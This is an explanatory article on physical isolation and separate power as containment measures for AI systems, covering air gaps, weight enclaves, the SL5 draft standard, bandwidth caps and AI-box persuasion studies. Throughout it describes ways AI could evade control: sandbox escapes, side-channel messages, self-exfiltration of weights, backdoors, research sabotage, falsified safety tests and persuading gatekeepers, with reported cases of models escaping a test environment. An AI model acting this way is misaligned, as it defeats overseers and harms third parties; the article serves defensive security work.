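# Physical isolation and separate power as safety measures for AI systems

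## What does it mean to isolate an AI system physically?

Physical isolation of an AI system means running it on computers that have no cable, radio or shared hardware connecting them to an outside network. It is meant to prevent outsiders from stealing or sabotaging the model, since a leading model is expensive to build and a stolen copy works as well as the original. It is also meant to limit the damage the model could do through an outside connection, since it may behave in ways its developer did not intend. A separate power supply consists of generation and wiring that can run a site without the public grid. The two measures are easy to confuse because both cut a site off from public infrastructure, but a site can have either one without the other.

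### What a network connection does for an AI system

A current AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report it wrote with the research institute RAND, describes them as the model's learnable parameters. During training, a program runs large amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output improves. Running the finished model on new input is called inference. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for instance by running code or using a browser.

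Anyone who obtains a model's weights over a network can run a copy, and the owner cannot get that copy back. Isolation is also attractive because so much of the value is in one file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts this with research know-how, which is scattered across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, so nobody can lock it up as a single object. Even for weights, isolating a data centre protects only the copies inside it. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, and expected them to scale that back.

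A network connection lets training data arrive without anyone carrying it, but harmful data can arrive the same way. During inference, it lets customers anywhere send requests, but gives attackers the same access to the model's inputs and outputs. The connection matters most for an agent, which could otherwise run code only on its local machine. Over the network, it can log in to other people's computers, install software there and, if it obtains its own weights, send them out. RAND's 2024 report on weight security concluded, in a passage quoted by SecurityWeek, that nobody could then feasibly protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers.

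Developers may also rely on isolation in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a model is safe enough to run in a stated setting. If the argument relies on the machine being disconnected, it does not apply to a connected machine.

### What counts as an air gap

Full separation is commonly called an air gap. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as one where the two systems have no physical connection and data moves between them "only manually, under human control". Data can therefore still cross an air gap, and the glossary gives the example of a person carrying a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the same wording in its own *Glossary*, but it describes that glossary as a collection of terms from many publications and advises against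 treating the entries as official definitions.

The phrase about physical connection leaves some doubt about whether a radio link counts. In 2022 a working group of the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and issuers of web certificates agree on security rules, discussed adding "or wirelessly" to the definition. In a message to that group, *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, Josefowitz (2022) objected that readers might then think they could rule out wireless connections by logical means, such as switching a radio off in software. Josefowitz wanted a stricter test, under which overcoming the separation requires physical manipulation that leaves evidence, such as a cable where none should be.

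That test helps distinguish physical from logical isolation. Physical isolation depends on the absence of cables, radios and shared hardware, while logical isolation relies on software or settings to separate hardware that is still connected. A bug, a mistaken setting or a stolen administrator's password can therefore undo logical isolation without anyone entering the building. The term "air gap" is commonly used for both. TechTarget, a publisher for IT buyers, counts "logical air gaps" as one type and describes them as systems on the same network with encryption and access rules between them. That arrangement does not meet Shirey's definition of an air gap, because the systems are still physically connected. Calling a system "air-gapped" therefore does not establish that it is physically isolated.

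### The ladder from a firewall to a machine with no link

Isolation comes in degrees. NIST guidance reproduced by ND-ISAC, a security association for the US defence industry, covers a range from routers and firewalls through virtualization to complete physical separation. Seven steps matter for AI systems. They are listed here in rough order of strength, and the main concern at each is what can still get through.

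A firewall is a device or program that checks traffic against a set of rules and lets through whatever they permit, in either direction. NIST's 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* notes that sites differ considerably in how they control outgoing traffic, and recommends rules as strict for outgoing traffic as for incoming. An AI system's outgoing traffic deserves at least that much care, since weights and an agent's commands would both leave that way.

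A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which a model's code runs. Most sandboxes use logical isolation, which means that the operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) blocks any request that goes beyond the restrictions. Many also have an allow-list of services that the system may still contact, such as a library of software packages. The system can exchange data with these services, and they may pass some of it on to third parties. A system can also get out through flaws in the sandbox software. For *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of security flaws for the major sandboxing and virtualization products. Every product they examined had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. In 2026, AI agents got out of restricted environments.

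An offline world is a stored copy of web pages and applications that a model uses instead of the live internet. An agent can place an order in a copied shop, for example, without a parcel leaving a warehouse. This removes one reason for having an allow-list, because nothing needs to be sent out. Making the copy still brings information in, and some of it may concern the people and machines around the model. Babcock and colleagues discussed virtual environments for this reason and wanted them to contain as few clues about the outside world as possible, but they doubted that anyone could prove a rich environment free of such clues. If the computer that holds the offline world has an internet connection, a flaw in the sandbox can also give the model access to the real web.

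The machines on an air-gapped network connect only to one another. Large models need a network because they are too big to train on one computer. People must carry training data and software updates in, and results out. Portable media are therefore the weak point, and NIST advises organisations to scan them before and after use and to reformat them before using them in different equipment.

Inside such a network, a developer can build a weight enclave, an inner and more strictly isolated network that holds the weights and the machines using them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), includes this arrangement. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, protection meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Researchers do most of their work on the outer network. Requests and answers can pass between the two networks, but a physical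 limit on outgoing bandwidth makes the connection too slow to carry the weights, which are far larger than any answer. Larger transfers have to leave on encrypted media.

A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction; NIST's *Data Diode* entry also calls it a "unidirectional gateway". It is hard to place on the ladder. By Shirey's definition it is not an air gap, because a cable runs through it and data flows without human help, and in the open direction it may let through more than a weight enclave would. But no change of settings can open the closed direction. If the link points outward, a site can send out logs or measurements while no commands can come in, but weights could leave by the same route. If it points inward, data and updates can come in, along with any malicious code hidden in them, but nothing can go out.

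The last arrangement is a single machine with no link to any other, whose operators type questions and read the answers from a screen. The operators still carry what they read out of the room, and a persuasive enough answer might lead one of them to do something unwise. Information may also escape through side channels, which are unintended paths such as timing, heat or power draw. Babcock and colleagues suggested that an AI could vary its computation so that the graph of its power use carried a message, or could hide text in the images it produced. They were speculating about future systems and reported no case of this happening. One of the strictest remedies they listed was to limit the output to a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order.

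### Network and power are separate questions

An AI system could send messages by varying its power draw, which is one of the few ways the electricity supply affects containment. Otherwise, physical isolation and separate power are independent, so a site can have both, only isolation, only separate power, or neither.

| Network | Power | Example | How data can leave | When the public grid fails |
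|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | Public grid | An ordinary cloud data centre | Over the network | Stops when its backup runs out |
| Connected | Own | A campus with its own gas plant and a fibre line | Over the network | Keeps running |
| Not connected | Public grid | An air-gapped room in an office building | By hand, or through a side channel | Stops when its backup runs out |
| Not connected | Own | A remote site with its own generators | By hand, or through a side channel | Keeps running |

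The campus with the gas plant supplies its own electricity, but it is not contained. A thief can reach its weights over the fibre line, and an agent running there can reach the rest of the internet, just as they could if the site bought its electricity from a utility. Being off the grid also removes one way of stopping the machines from outside, because no utility can switch them off.

A blackout will stop an agent running in an air-gapped room on the public grid, but the power cable gives the agent no ordinary means of contacting anyone. The remaining risk from the cable can be addressed without a generator. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for power conditioning, a form of filtering, along with radio shielding. Grid failure can still weaken security indirectly by disabling cameras and sensors, and NIST suggests that operators consider whether these devices need their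 own backup supply.

Adding a separate power supply to an air-gapped AI system does not automatically make it safer, because a private power plant has its own control computers. NIST's guide describes how such industrial systems, once designed to work without outside connections, are increasingly tied into business networks and cloud services. If the plant's supplier monitors it remotely, the site has a new network line. If the plant's controls also exchange data with the computers it powers, for example to match output to demand, those computers are no longer air-gapped.

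### Where the idea came from

Military and intelligence users were isolating computers long before anyone proposed it for AI. ABC-CLIO's encyclopedia entry *Air Gapping* lists them as users of the method, along with financial firms and some advocacy groups. It also uses the term for the procedure of moving material between classified and unclassified machines, commonly from the unclassified "low side" to the classified side, so people who worked with air gaps expected material to cross them regularly. Industry isolated its control systems for a different reason. They had to run a process safely and reliably, and they did not need outside connections to do it. According to NIST, industry added those connections later to increase business agility and lower costs.

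Writers on AI took up the idea as a thought experiment about machines more intelligent than people, under names such as "boxing" and "confinement". Many doubted that it would work. Babcock and colleagues cite the writer Vernor Vinge, who thought confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment, an informal study of whether an AI could talk a person into letting it out of confinement. Roman Yampolskiy, one of Babcock's two co-authors, had earlier treated confinement as a computer science problem and proposed ways to limit what an AI could communicate to its operators. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested tripwires, monitors that shut the system down when it appears to behave dangerously.

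The 2017 guidelines try to turn this literature into practical security engineering. They concern artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human ability at most intellectual tasks, which did not exist. They assume that such a system would tend to seek self-preservation and resources whatever its goals, but acknowledge that this might be false, in which case the real problem would be easier than the one they plan for. They sort measures by how burdensome they are. Light containment covers what a researcher can switch on with little trouble, such as firewalls and sandboxes. Medium containment adds modest overheads, such as specialised hardware or a virtual environment in place of the real world. Heavy containment is for a superintelligent system and includes putting the data centre somewhere very hard to reach. The guidelines expect that developers in a race would refuse the heavy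 measures, since anyone who applied them would fall behind.

Babcock and colleagues give an unranked list of five containment mechanisms, beginning with "physical isolation, aka airgapping". The other four are software barriers: programming languages that prevent the introduction of new code, operating-system sandboxes, virtual machines, and emulators that imitate a processor instruction by instruction. They wanted a container to combine as many of the five as it could, so that one flaw would not defeat all of its protections. They expected particular difficulty with graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in training, because the software that drives them is complicated and needs deep access to the hardware.

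They regarded containment as a temporary measure for testing a system until its developers had made it safe by other means. They agreed that, in the settings they had in mind, a laboratory could simply unplug the network cable. But this would not stop an AI from falsifying its safety tests, tampering with the systems that monitored it, or altering the hardware so that some part of it remained after the test.

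## Which failures can isolation prevent, and which does it leave?

Physical isolation works by removing routes into and out of a system, so it helps most against failures that need a network connection across the barrier. It helps much less against failures that stay on one side or cross inside something people meant to carry. The table applies this to nine failures at an air-gapped site whose staff bring data in and take results out by hand.

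| Failure | What isolation does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders steal the weights | Stops theft over a network | Theft in person or through staff |
| Outsiders take over the machines | Stops live control | Malicious code that arrives on a disk and acts alone |
| A model copies its own weights out | Stops copying over a network | Copies inside the site, or one that a person carries out |
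| An agent attacks third parties | Stops it | Attacks on other machines inside |
| An insider turns malicious | Slows it | Misuse of legitimate access |
| Someone tampers with hardware or training data | Mostly misses it | Faults that staff bring in with ordinary supplies |
| A model sabotages research inside | Misses it | All of it |
| People carry out harmful designs or code | Slows it, since people can check first | Whatever the checkers fail to recognise |
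| A model persuades its operators | Limits whom it can reach | Every conversation with an operator |

### Theft, takeover and escape

To steal a model's weights, an outsider has to reach the file that holds them, copy it and get the copy out. Without a network, the thief can't do any of this remotely and must enter the building or recruit someone who works there. A weight enclave that keeps a slow link for answers relies instead on limiting how much data can leave. Neither measure fully prevents distillation, a less direct kind of theft in which a competitor trains an imitation on the model's answers. *Threat Model*, a chapter of the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, counts a model's outputs among the assets to protect because they could be used this way. Isolation helps against distillation only by limiting how many people can collect answers.

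An air gap is better at preventing remote control than at preventing damage. On a connected network, an intruder can send commands to a machine, see the results and adjust, which an air gap prevents. Malicious code may still arrive on an infected disk, but its author has to decide in advance what it will do and may never learn whether it worked. Such code can still do damage, since it needs no further orders to corrupt files.

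To copy its own weights out, a model needs the same kind of route as a thief, but it starts from inside, possibly on the machines that hold the weights. The news outlet Transformer, in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, described a scenario that worries researchers at the leading companies, in which a capable model leaves its sandbox and copies itself and the company's research code to a server the company does not control. A model at an isolated site cannot reach such a server, but it may still be able to reach other equipment in the building. The hardware tampering that Babcock and colleagues feared includes hiding dormant copies of the model in firmware, the software built into devices. These copies become dangerous once someone reconnects the equipment or moves it elsewhere.

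Isolation protects most completely against an agent that attacks third parties. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had left a restricted environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. On an air-gapped network, the same attempt would not have reached anyone. This protection holds even if the model misbehaves and nobody notices the attack in time.

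### What staff bring in and take out

Every isolated site needs people with legitimate access. Transformer points out that researchers who evaluate models often work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the released versions. A malicious insider could pass the weights to a foreign government or use one of these variants to organise a cyberattack. An air gap slows both plans, because the weights have to leave on a physical object and the attack cannot start from the isolated machines.

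Isolation also reduces the number of people who need watching. Babcock and colleagues thought developers could screen and train these few people carefully. They warned, however, that an employee might release a system for ideological reasons and that a laboratory with a working prototype would attract spies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes both sophisticated insiders and hostile states in its threat model. *Open Questions*, another chapter of the draft standard, leaves open whether companies' own vetting is sufficient at SL5 or whether governments must help, for instance by sharing information.

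Tampering usually happens before an item reaches the barrier. Someone alters a chip at the factory, or plants documents on the web that later end up in a training set, and staff then bring the chip or data inside as ordinary supplies. Poisoned data can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Isolation does make tampering less useful to the attacker. An altered chip cannot send data back over a network, and an outsider who cannot send the model requests will struggle to supply the input that triggers the backdoor. But the backdoor is part of the weights, so any copy of them contains it, including a later public release.

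Staff would have to catch the poisoned data on its way in, but *Open Questions* doubts that anyone can reliably detect it if a sophisticated adversary prepared it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme against theft, malicious modification and sabotage that covers hardware, software, personnel and facilities. Cutting a site's cables is mainly a facility measure and leaves most of the hardware and personnel work undone.

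Isolation does not prevent a model from sabotaging research, because the model, the code and the results are all inside the barrier. AI models now write much of the code that companies use to build and test later models. Transformer describes how a capable model could alter numbers, hide an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards a dead end, perhaps only as a side effect of trying too hard to follow its instructions. It also cites a Reuters report that a model in use inside OpenAI left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. Sabotage affects the outside world if the company relies on a falsified safety test when it decides to release a model.

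Babcock and colleagues proposed tripwires inside the container for such cases. Technical tripwires would monitor how the system runs, and might shut it down if it had modified its own code. Semantic tripwires would check the content of its reasoning, for example for a plan to deceive its developers. In 2017, the group thought it was too early to design semantic tripwires in detail, because nobody had yet developed the algorithms these would inspect. The group also worried that developers would switch off tripwires that seemed to raise false alarms.

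Harm can also come from the outputs that people deliberately take off the site, which are the reason for running the system. An engineer may take away a program with a flaw that nobody has spotted, or a chemist may take away a design whose dangers nobody has understood. The air gap gives people time to examine these outputs before anyone uses them. How much that helps depends on whether the people examining them can understand them.

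### The two claims behind the isolation argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could rely on isolation in a formal safety case. The argument from isolation is one of the paper's "control arguments", which hold that a system cannot cause a catastrophe given the restrictions its developer has placed on it. Its two premises are that the system can influence the world only through a small number of intended channels, such as conversations with a few trusted developers, and that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome through those channels.

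The argument depends on both premises, so the risk is at most the chance that an unintended channel exists plus the chance of unacceptable harm through the intended ones. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% over the period of use as an example of an acceptable threshold. A perfect air gap would reduce the chance of an unintended channel to zero, but if the chance of catastrophic harm through ordinary conversation were 1%, the risk would still be ten times that threshold.

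Clymer and colleagues rate the isolation argument as strong on practicality, strong on maximum strength and weak on scalability. The practicality rating means that a leading AI company could use the argument within a year, without fundamental research. The maximum strength rating means that the argument could, at its best, bring the risk of catastrophe below acceptable levels on its own. The scalability rating means that the argument does not extend to systems able to automate half of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in at least one of the ten largest economies. The paper's more detailed discussion inconsistently labels scalability "moderate", but the reason given there fits the weak rating: most cognitive tasks require interaction with the world, so an isolated system could not automate half of them.

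That reason is about usefulness and does not explain why an isolated system would become less safe as it became more capable. The explanation lies in how developers would support the premise that the channels are harmless. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, first lists the ways the system or its users might cause harm. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that the system could complete if it were able to carry out the harmful plans. For an isolated system, one proxy task might be to write a program with a flaw that reviewers overlook. The developers train the system on demonstrations of the task in case it is concealing an ability. If it still fails, they conclude that it could not carry out the real plan either.

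Greater capability can undermine this procedure in several ways, even if the air gap is flawless. The system may begin to succeed at the exercises. Even if it fails them, it may have options that the red team never listed, because a system that produces superhuman work might also produce superhuman plans for evasion. A sufficiently advanced system might resist the training meant to reveal its abilities. Its ordinary output may also become too difficult for people to assess, which matters a great deal at a site where human inspection is the last check before something leaves.

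Clymer and colleagues see advantages for the red team, which knows about countermeasures that the system does not, can try again after a failure, and can use AI assistance. A system that does superhuman research may also be unable to devote enough of its computation to planning an escape. For these reasons, they rate control arguments in general as moderate to strong on scalability. In 2024, they could also point to a wide margin of safety, since GPT-4 appeared far from able to steal its own weights. That margin is gone for models that can leave a restricted environment and break into another company, so a developer would now need to test the premise on its own system.

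### Can a system talk its way out?

Persuasion is the hardest of the remaining channels to close. Operators have to read what the system writes, and they can plug in a cable or carry out a disk. Babcock and colleagues noted that someone might also release a system by accident, because the necessary action can look harmless, especially to a non-expert who does not know what a particular plug does.

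The AI-box experiment began in 2002, when Yudkowsky held two role-plays over text chat. He played a boxed AI, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper hadn't let him out after a session of at least two hours, Yudkowsky would pay them. Nathan Russell played for $10 in March and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both let him out. Yudkowsky later reported three more games in *Shut up and do the impossible!* By then people were offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first of these games, lost the next two and stopped.

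He wrote a full set of rules after the second game. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player cannot offer real money, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and voluntarily. That last requirement makes the game harder for the AI player than a real escape might be, because a gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint for a dangerous machine has not yet lost. Other rules make the game easier for the AI player. One gatekeeper has sole authority and may not consult friends, and the AI player decides the result of any test, including whether a supposed cancer cure works.

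The players also agree to reveal nothing except the outcome. Yudkowsky wanted to stop onlookers from saying they would have resisted whatever argument he used. But the secrecy prevents anyone from checking whether the gatekeepers believed they were facing a realistic choice or treated release as an interesting move in a game. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

If his account is accurate, some people who firmly intended to keep the box shut opened it anyway, even against a human opponent. Five games with volunteers cannot establish how often this would happen, and the volunteers had no professional duty to refuse. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* makes this objection, noting that prison guards rarely let prisoners go, even prisoners cleverer than they are. Later players have had mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper —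 and lost* describes a defeat, while Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported a win in each role and rewrote the rules afterwards.

### Measuring persuasion against experts

Far better evidence about AI persuasion now exists, although it does not come from isolated systems. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with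 an AI about something non-political.

The researchers tried to give the human side every advantage. They ran a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people to find the most persuasive, and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still had a larger effect than every human group.

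| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The result most relevant to a gatekeeper is that 48% of people who initially opposed the proposal supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

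Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters' deficit relative to the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, although the improvement in their own performance was not statistically significant. Restricting the AI worked better. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

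The likely explanation is the number of claims each AI made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the number of claims closely predicted the persuasive effect. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. This suggests that operators at an isolated site cannot reliably judge whether the system is telling the truth by how much they feel they have learned from it.

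The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller step than breaking a security rule. The participants were also paid volunteers talking with strangers about policy, whereas the operators of an isolated system would know they were dealing with an AI and could train for it. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. This fading does little to protect an isolated site,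 because an operator has to give way only once. An operator may also talk with the same system every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues have not yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The study shows that current models can shift opinions better than skilled people can, but it doesn't estimate how often a trained operator would open the barrier.

### Narrower outputs and more reviewers

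One way to limit persuasion is to restrict the system's output. Babcock and colleagues' strictest option, a small number of yes-or-no answers, would leave the system almost no room to persuade. Twenty such answers can form about a million combinations, roughly the information in four random letters. The system could still mislead with a wrong answer, but it could not build a relationship or make an argument.

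Preventing a modern model from writing freely would remove most of its usefulness, since it could no longer deliver a program, a proof or an explanation. A softer version would let it write freely but at human speed. In the experiments, that reduced the AI's persuasiveness to the level of coached elite debaters, which is still high for an operator to face. The model would also still lose much of its usefulness. At the researchers' target of 51 words every 92 seconds, it would write about 16,000 words in an eight-hour day, while the most capable systems that Clymer and colleagues consider would produce thousands of pages of technical research in the same day.

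Developers could also keep the system from learning about the people it talks to. Babcock and colleagues suggested withholding personal details about the researchers, along with books on psychology, negotiation and salesmanship, and preventing the system from accumulating knowledge of its operators across runs. They acknowledged that this conflicts with another safety method, training a system to learn what people value, because information about people's preferences is also useful for manipulating them.

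A site can also require several people to agree before anything leaves it. Yudkowsky's rules excluded this, though he suggested a committee of gatekeepers as a variant for others to try. If a message had a 10% chance of persuading each of three reviewers, it would persuade all three once in a thousand times if their judgements were independent, but they are unlikely to be independent if all three read the same text. Choosing reviewers from different backgrounds may not help much, since the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was significantly more persuasive than human persuaders in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups they examined.

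Reviewers would be less exposed if some of them saw only the proposed action, such as connecting a particular machine, without the system's reasons for it. This works for a simple request, but not for a long program or a scientific design, which a reviewer cannot judge without studying what the system wrote. Each additional reviewer also adds a delay, which grows with the amount of work the system produces.

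## How is an isolated AI facility designed?

Plans for isolated AI facilities commonly refer to a scale of five security levels that RAND (2024) drew up after interviewing 32 experts, most of them from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each level lists measures that should stop a particular class of attacker. Level 2 consists mainly of ordinary good security practice applied everywhere, and it does not yet cover insiders. From level 3 upwards, each level makes the model weights harder to reach.

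| Level | Attackers it should stop | How isolated the weights are | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, malicious insiders | On dedicated, guarded machines, behind software that makes copying hard | 2 |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | In isolated storage, with a hardware limit on the output rate | 4 |
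| 5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | On a completely separate network, except in production use | 8 |

RAND is less confident about stopping stronger attackers. It expects a system at level 3 or 4 to "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant for, but level 5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most of them. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones, with some thinking that level 3 was enough against anybody and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5.

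### The attackers that the SL5 draft plans for

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a draft standard, a first attempt to turn level 5 (SL5) into detailed requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Version 0.1 therefore focuses on measures that take years to arrange, such as special buildings and new chips. It is written as additions to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls.

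The adversary in its threat model is an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They have expertise years ahead of anything public, and they can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. They may want to steal a model, tamper with it or disable it.

Thiergart and colleagues intend their design mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. They argue that such a company would increasingly get value from a model by using it for internal research rather than by selling access to it. This makes an air gap more realistic than it first appears, because the company could keep its best model off public networks and still profit from it. The design is much less suitable for a company that depends on answering customers' requests.

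The threat model also counts misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as a kind of insider. However, this version has no measures specific to them. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to address much of the same threat and say that later versions will probably deal with misaligned models more directly. The two threats do overlap for theft of the weights, but much less for sabotage of research or manipulation of staff.

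### Walls, doors and staff

The building is the outermost part of the design. Thiergart and colleagues divide a site into red zones, where staff may store or process protected information, and black zones, which have no network path to that information. Both kinds of zone may be in the same building. Every machine on the protected network and every desk where someone uses that network must be in a red zone.

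The rules for red zones come from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for its most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that muffles conversation, and windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. People enter through a small vestibule with two interlocking doors, which prevents anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. If an alarm sounds, guards must respond within 15 minutes if staff have locked protected material away, or within five if it has been left out.

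Radio shielding surrounds the whole red zone. Inside it, the machines that handle the most sensitive models also need cabinets that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Both layers are there mainly because a state can reconstruct information from stray emissions. Thiergart and colleagues also mention that an advanced model might vary its emissions to send messages, much as Babcock and colleagues imagined a model doing with its power draw.

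Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the highest level may enter a red zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present there at all times. Two people must also approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian from the highest level. A company can enforce this approval rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone.

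Under these rules, a spy service has to recruit two people instead of one. The rules protect less well against a persuasive model if both people have been reading its output. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

The company's own security chief or site manager certifies that a red zone meets the rules, so a company in a hurry would be judging its own building. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

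### Is a network that spans several cities still air-gapped?

The draft prohibits all connections between the protected network and outside networks. New data first goes to a physically separate staging area for screening. But the protected network may include several data centres, as well as offices in a city such as San Francisco, so a researcher there could use a model in another state without leaving the network.

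Whether this arrangement is an air gap depends on what the links between the sites run through. Shirey's definition concerns the separation between two systems, so a company can treat all its sites as one system and ask whether that system is physically connected to anything else. If the company lays its own fibre and connects it to nobody else's equipment, the network is air-gapped, however long the fibre is.

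If the link instead passes through a telecoms company's equipment, the isolation is logical, because the sites share hardware with outside networks and only encryption keeps the traffic apart. Thiergart and colleagues call the whole network air-gapped and rely on encryption for the links between sites, so their use of the term covers both kinds of link. Anyone writing a safety case for a model on such a network would have to specify which kind they assume.

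Traffic between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Someone who taps the line would see when data moves and how much, but not what it contains. Traffic from a weight enclave must also travel through a hardened conduit with alarms whenever it leaves a red zone, even if it is already encrypted. Such a conduit is practical between neighbouring buildings but much harder to build between cities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several encryption devices.

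### Inside a weight enclave

Each weight enclave must fit within a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Training, inference and any research that reads the weights directly take place inside the enclave. This is a problem for companies that want to train one model across several sites, because the chips normally exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites might exchange updates once a day on encrypted disks, but they acknowledge that training across sites may prove infeasible.

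Only software on an approved list may run inside an enclave. It must pass testing and then be cryptographically signed, and the AI chips check the signature before running it. Researchers may not write and run code interactively there, although many of them normally work that way. The wider network is less strict. Code that a model writes for an experiment runs there in a confined environment, away from the model's weights, which makes it harder for the model to use the experiment to copy itself.

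A signature proves that an approved person released a piece of code and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code is harmless. Approved operations may also leak data when someone combines them in an unapproved way, and current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

The draft calls for chips that protect the weights even from the host computer. Data would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt it internally and encrypt any results before the host could read them. An attacker who took over the host would find nothing usable. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for part of this protection, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks on the chip. Because chip makers fix such features years before a product goes on sale, buyers have to ask for them during the design phase.

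### How a limit on outgoing data protects the weights

In the SL5 draft, hardware caps an enclave's outgoing link at a fixed number of bits per second, regardless of the software on either side. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the reasoning behind such limits. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they broke in. The limit therefore works even if nobody notices the theft, whether the thief is a spy or the model.

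If a model has one trillion parameters, each stored as one byte (eight bits), its weights total 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the link gives the time a thief would need to copy them.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time at 8 bits per parameter | Time at 1 bit per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 12 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 3.2 years |

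The last column shows the effect of compression. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, who thought that a thief could probably compress the weights to about one bit per parameter, and possibly less. That would divide every theft time by eight. Their estimate assumes that the thief has the resources to retrain the model to repair the damage from compression. At 10 kilobits per second, the theft would still take more than three years, by which time the model might be out of date. At 1 megabit per second, it would take less than two weeks instead of three months.

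Compression can also help the defender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that ordinary text compresses much better than weights, so a site could compress its legitimate output and lower the limit. A site that compressed its text fourfold could send the same answers at 2.5 kilobits per second, and at that rate even the compressed weights would take almost 13 years to leave.

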